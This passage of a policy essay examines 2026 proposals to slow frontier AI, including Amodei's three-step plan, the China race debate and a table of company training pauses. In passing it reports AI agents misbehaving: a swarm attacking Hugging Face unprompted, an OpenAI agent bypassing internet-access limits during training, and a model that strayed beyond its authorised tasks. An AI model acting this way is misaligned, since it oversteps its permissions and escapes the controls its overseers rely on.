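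These positions are hard to reconcile. Zuckerberg doesn't want any single superintelligence to win, but he opposes a slowdown because America might lose its lead. He could reply that he wants balance among people and companies, and that a lead for the Chinese government would be the kind of concentrated power he fears. But he also promised to release more of Meta's models for anyone to download, including Chinese developers. The model Meta released that day, Muse Glimmer, runs on a home computer and would give them little advantage, but Meta also plans to release a version of its much stronger Muse Spark.

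Zuckerberg may be in a different race. According to CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*, he wants Washington to lower barriers that make it harder for American open models to compete with foreign ones. That is a contest for users, as is the race David Sacks describes, which America wins if the world runs on its technology. Openness helps attract users, and a lead of several months matters mostly because customers like good products.

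Zuckerberg also wrote that he does not understand why people who expect AI to end most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future". Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, read his remarks on concentrated power as indirect criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies have argued since their founding that somebody else would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. Zuckerberg's question is a good one, but it counts against the race argument he uses elsewhere in the essay.

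### Amodei's plan

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, quotes his accusation that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published a call to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown a swarm of AI agents working devotedly towards something nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He said less severe incidents had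 happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

He also explained that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive anyone in a sustained way or act on their own. Studying them for safety was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, and he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. This directly answers people who count the deaths that delay would cause, because their argument depends on how much the extra time would improve safety.

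His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check what it does during training as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
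3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also committed OpenAI to admitting outside evaluators. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model on its own over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

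### Slowing down and staying ahead

Amodei's view of China is close to that of people who want to race. He argued that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported tighter limits on chips, better protection against theft and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. Gao and Amodei signed the same letter, but Gao described the race itself as the danger, while Amodei also fears losing it.

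Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, comes closest to rejecting the premise. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all those things irrelevant. Amodei can't easily avoid that last question, because he himself fears runaway swarms.

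The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticizes Amodei for wanting America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible, because America's lead would grow if both countries slowed down but China slowed more. The difficulty is persuading China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Such a threat works only if the United States would withdraw it in return for a deal. Amodei instead wants to keep export controls in place while the two countries negotiate.

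The New Indian Express also describes a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with four possible outcomes. Both countries may pause, both may race, or both may prefer a pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. The newspaper says Amodei's essay fits this fourth outcome. It reports that in the model, Subversion ends when the country behind comes to fear catastrophe more, not when it gets fewer chips. Chip controls could still help in practice, since a country without enough chips may sprint and fail to overtake the leader. But the model's result is a reason to tell Beijing a good deal about what went wrong at Hugging Face. By the newspaper's count, Amodei wrote three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing such information.

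The language used to describe China may also affect the prospects for cooperation. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci objects to Amodei's use of "grave danger" and "militarily existential" for China, a country Amodei hopes to negotiate with. Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, but admits that the study did not test political leaders.

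Verification is the weakest part of the plan. Amodei offered the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet missiles, as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. It adds that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. Evaluators inside a company could see the difference, which is why Amodei puts them first. China and the United States would both have to let such evaluators into their laboratories before either government could trust a speed limit.

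### Would China take the lead?

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks's case against the United States slowing down alone: it is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." This assumes that China would not slow down if the United States did.

In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tested that assumption. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Chinese developers learn from American models' answers, published ideas, leaks and seeing which methods work. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, who loses some of the shelter if the leader slows down.

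If American companies finished their models on schedule but held each one back for six more months of tests, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and ChinaTalk expects the true gap would stay about the same. China would appear closer, though, because outsiders compare released models. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI for research would slow development itself, and ChinaTalk thinks they would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

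The estimate could be wrong, because spies can steal unreleased models and a country with good researchers may start making its own advances once it has no leader to follow. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that openly favours slower AI development, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If the chip controls hold, that makes China less likely to overtake the United States quickly. Both analyses suggest that the United States could slow down modestly without an agreement and still stay ahead, which is a stronger claim than most of the July signatories made.

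### What Washington and Beijing did

President Trump rejected the proposal within days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI wins. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter." If they believe this, they have little reason to accept any agreement that might end America's lead, however well inspectors could check compliance.

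Within two weeks, however, Trump's government took two steps towards coordination with China. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi, it announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The different names are consistent with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that the governments do not agree on what they are competing for. The next day, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

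On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and its measures concern how carefully companies build AI rather than how fast. A hotline to Beijing would not slow development either. Trump accepted the parts of the reformers' programme that would not slow anyone down. Similarly, the race argument had done the least damage to state laws that caused no delay.

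China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology, Alberto reports. The newspaper could make this case easily because Amodei insisted on export controls.

### Who stopped, and for how long

OpenAI and Anthropic made a series of pauses in 2026, with each company deciding on its own. The dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and news reports. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means training by trial and reward.

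| Made public | Company | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, tests and tool use for its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards |
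| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's September pause came after another agent got around limits on its internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

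Gao had written that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. These pauses show that companies will stop parts of their work alone, at least for weeks and after an embarrassing incident involving their own systems. No incident prompted the last pause. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan website, Amodei moved the start of training from November to January to improve the next model's security and alignment, and said he would extend the delay if progress was too slow. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

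Rivals kept working. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents. But Google must have begun training those models well before Anthropic's delay, so the releases don't show that it sped up to exploit anyone's pause. OpenAI's August pauses did not set it back much either, since it began to release GPT-6 Astra, then its strongest model, on 3 September. Investors did not clearly approve or disapprove, and the big companies' spending plans barely changed.

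Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because an American laboratory seldom leads the next one by more than a few months, or Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. On his figures, six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over Google but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. The delay reduces the American lead by even less than that, because the lead depends on the country's best developer. While Google carries on, Anthropic can fall behind it without shrinking the country's lead. The delay also went further than the February policy required, since Amodei says a large lead over other American companies is rare.

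### The leader's interest

A slowdown that binds every company would benefit whichever one is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made his proposal, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race for customers and investors is dangerous, but does not trust the industry to police itself. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Freedom Bunker quotes a similar complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who said that the rules would favour companies that can pay for large legal teams and that Amodei said nothing about controlling the officials who would hold the kill switch.

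The suspicion is reasonable, but Anthropic delayed its own model while Google released four, which a company that only wanted to freeze the ranking would not have done. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause. A company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would normally ask for the opposite. This is moderately good evidence of sincerity, but it would be stronger if outsiders could confirm that Anthropic would otherwise have started training in November, since a company can call any late project a safety measure.

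Embedded evaluators could check that. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have so far let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

A person's position in the race is also a poor guide to their motives, because anyone who asks for a slowdown has a position in it. In 2023 people could suspect Musk of wanting time to catch up, and in 2026 they could suspect Amodei of wanting to stay ahead. Karpf's objection is about who should set the pace, and it supports having legislators set it by law at least as well as it supports going faster. Amodei himself wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

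### A speed limit, but no pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for a law requiring audits, embedded evaluators and a limit on AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days before a new frontier model may help with research on future models, except for safety work. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If each wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, two waits would use up America's lead over China of about six months. America would actually lose less of its lead than that, because researchers could keep using the previous model and Chinese developers would have less to copy.

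Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first concerns a race. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to answer the writer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still say no, in which case even an easily verified agreement with China would not persuade him to support a pause.
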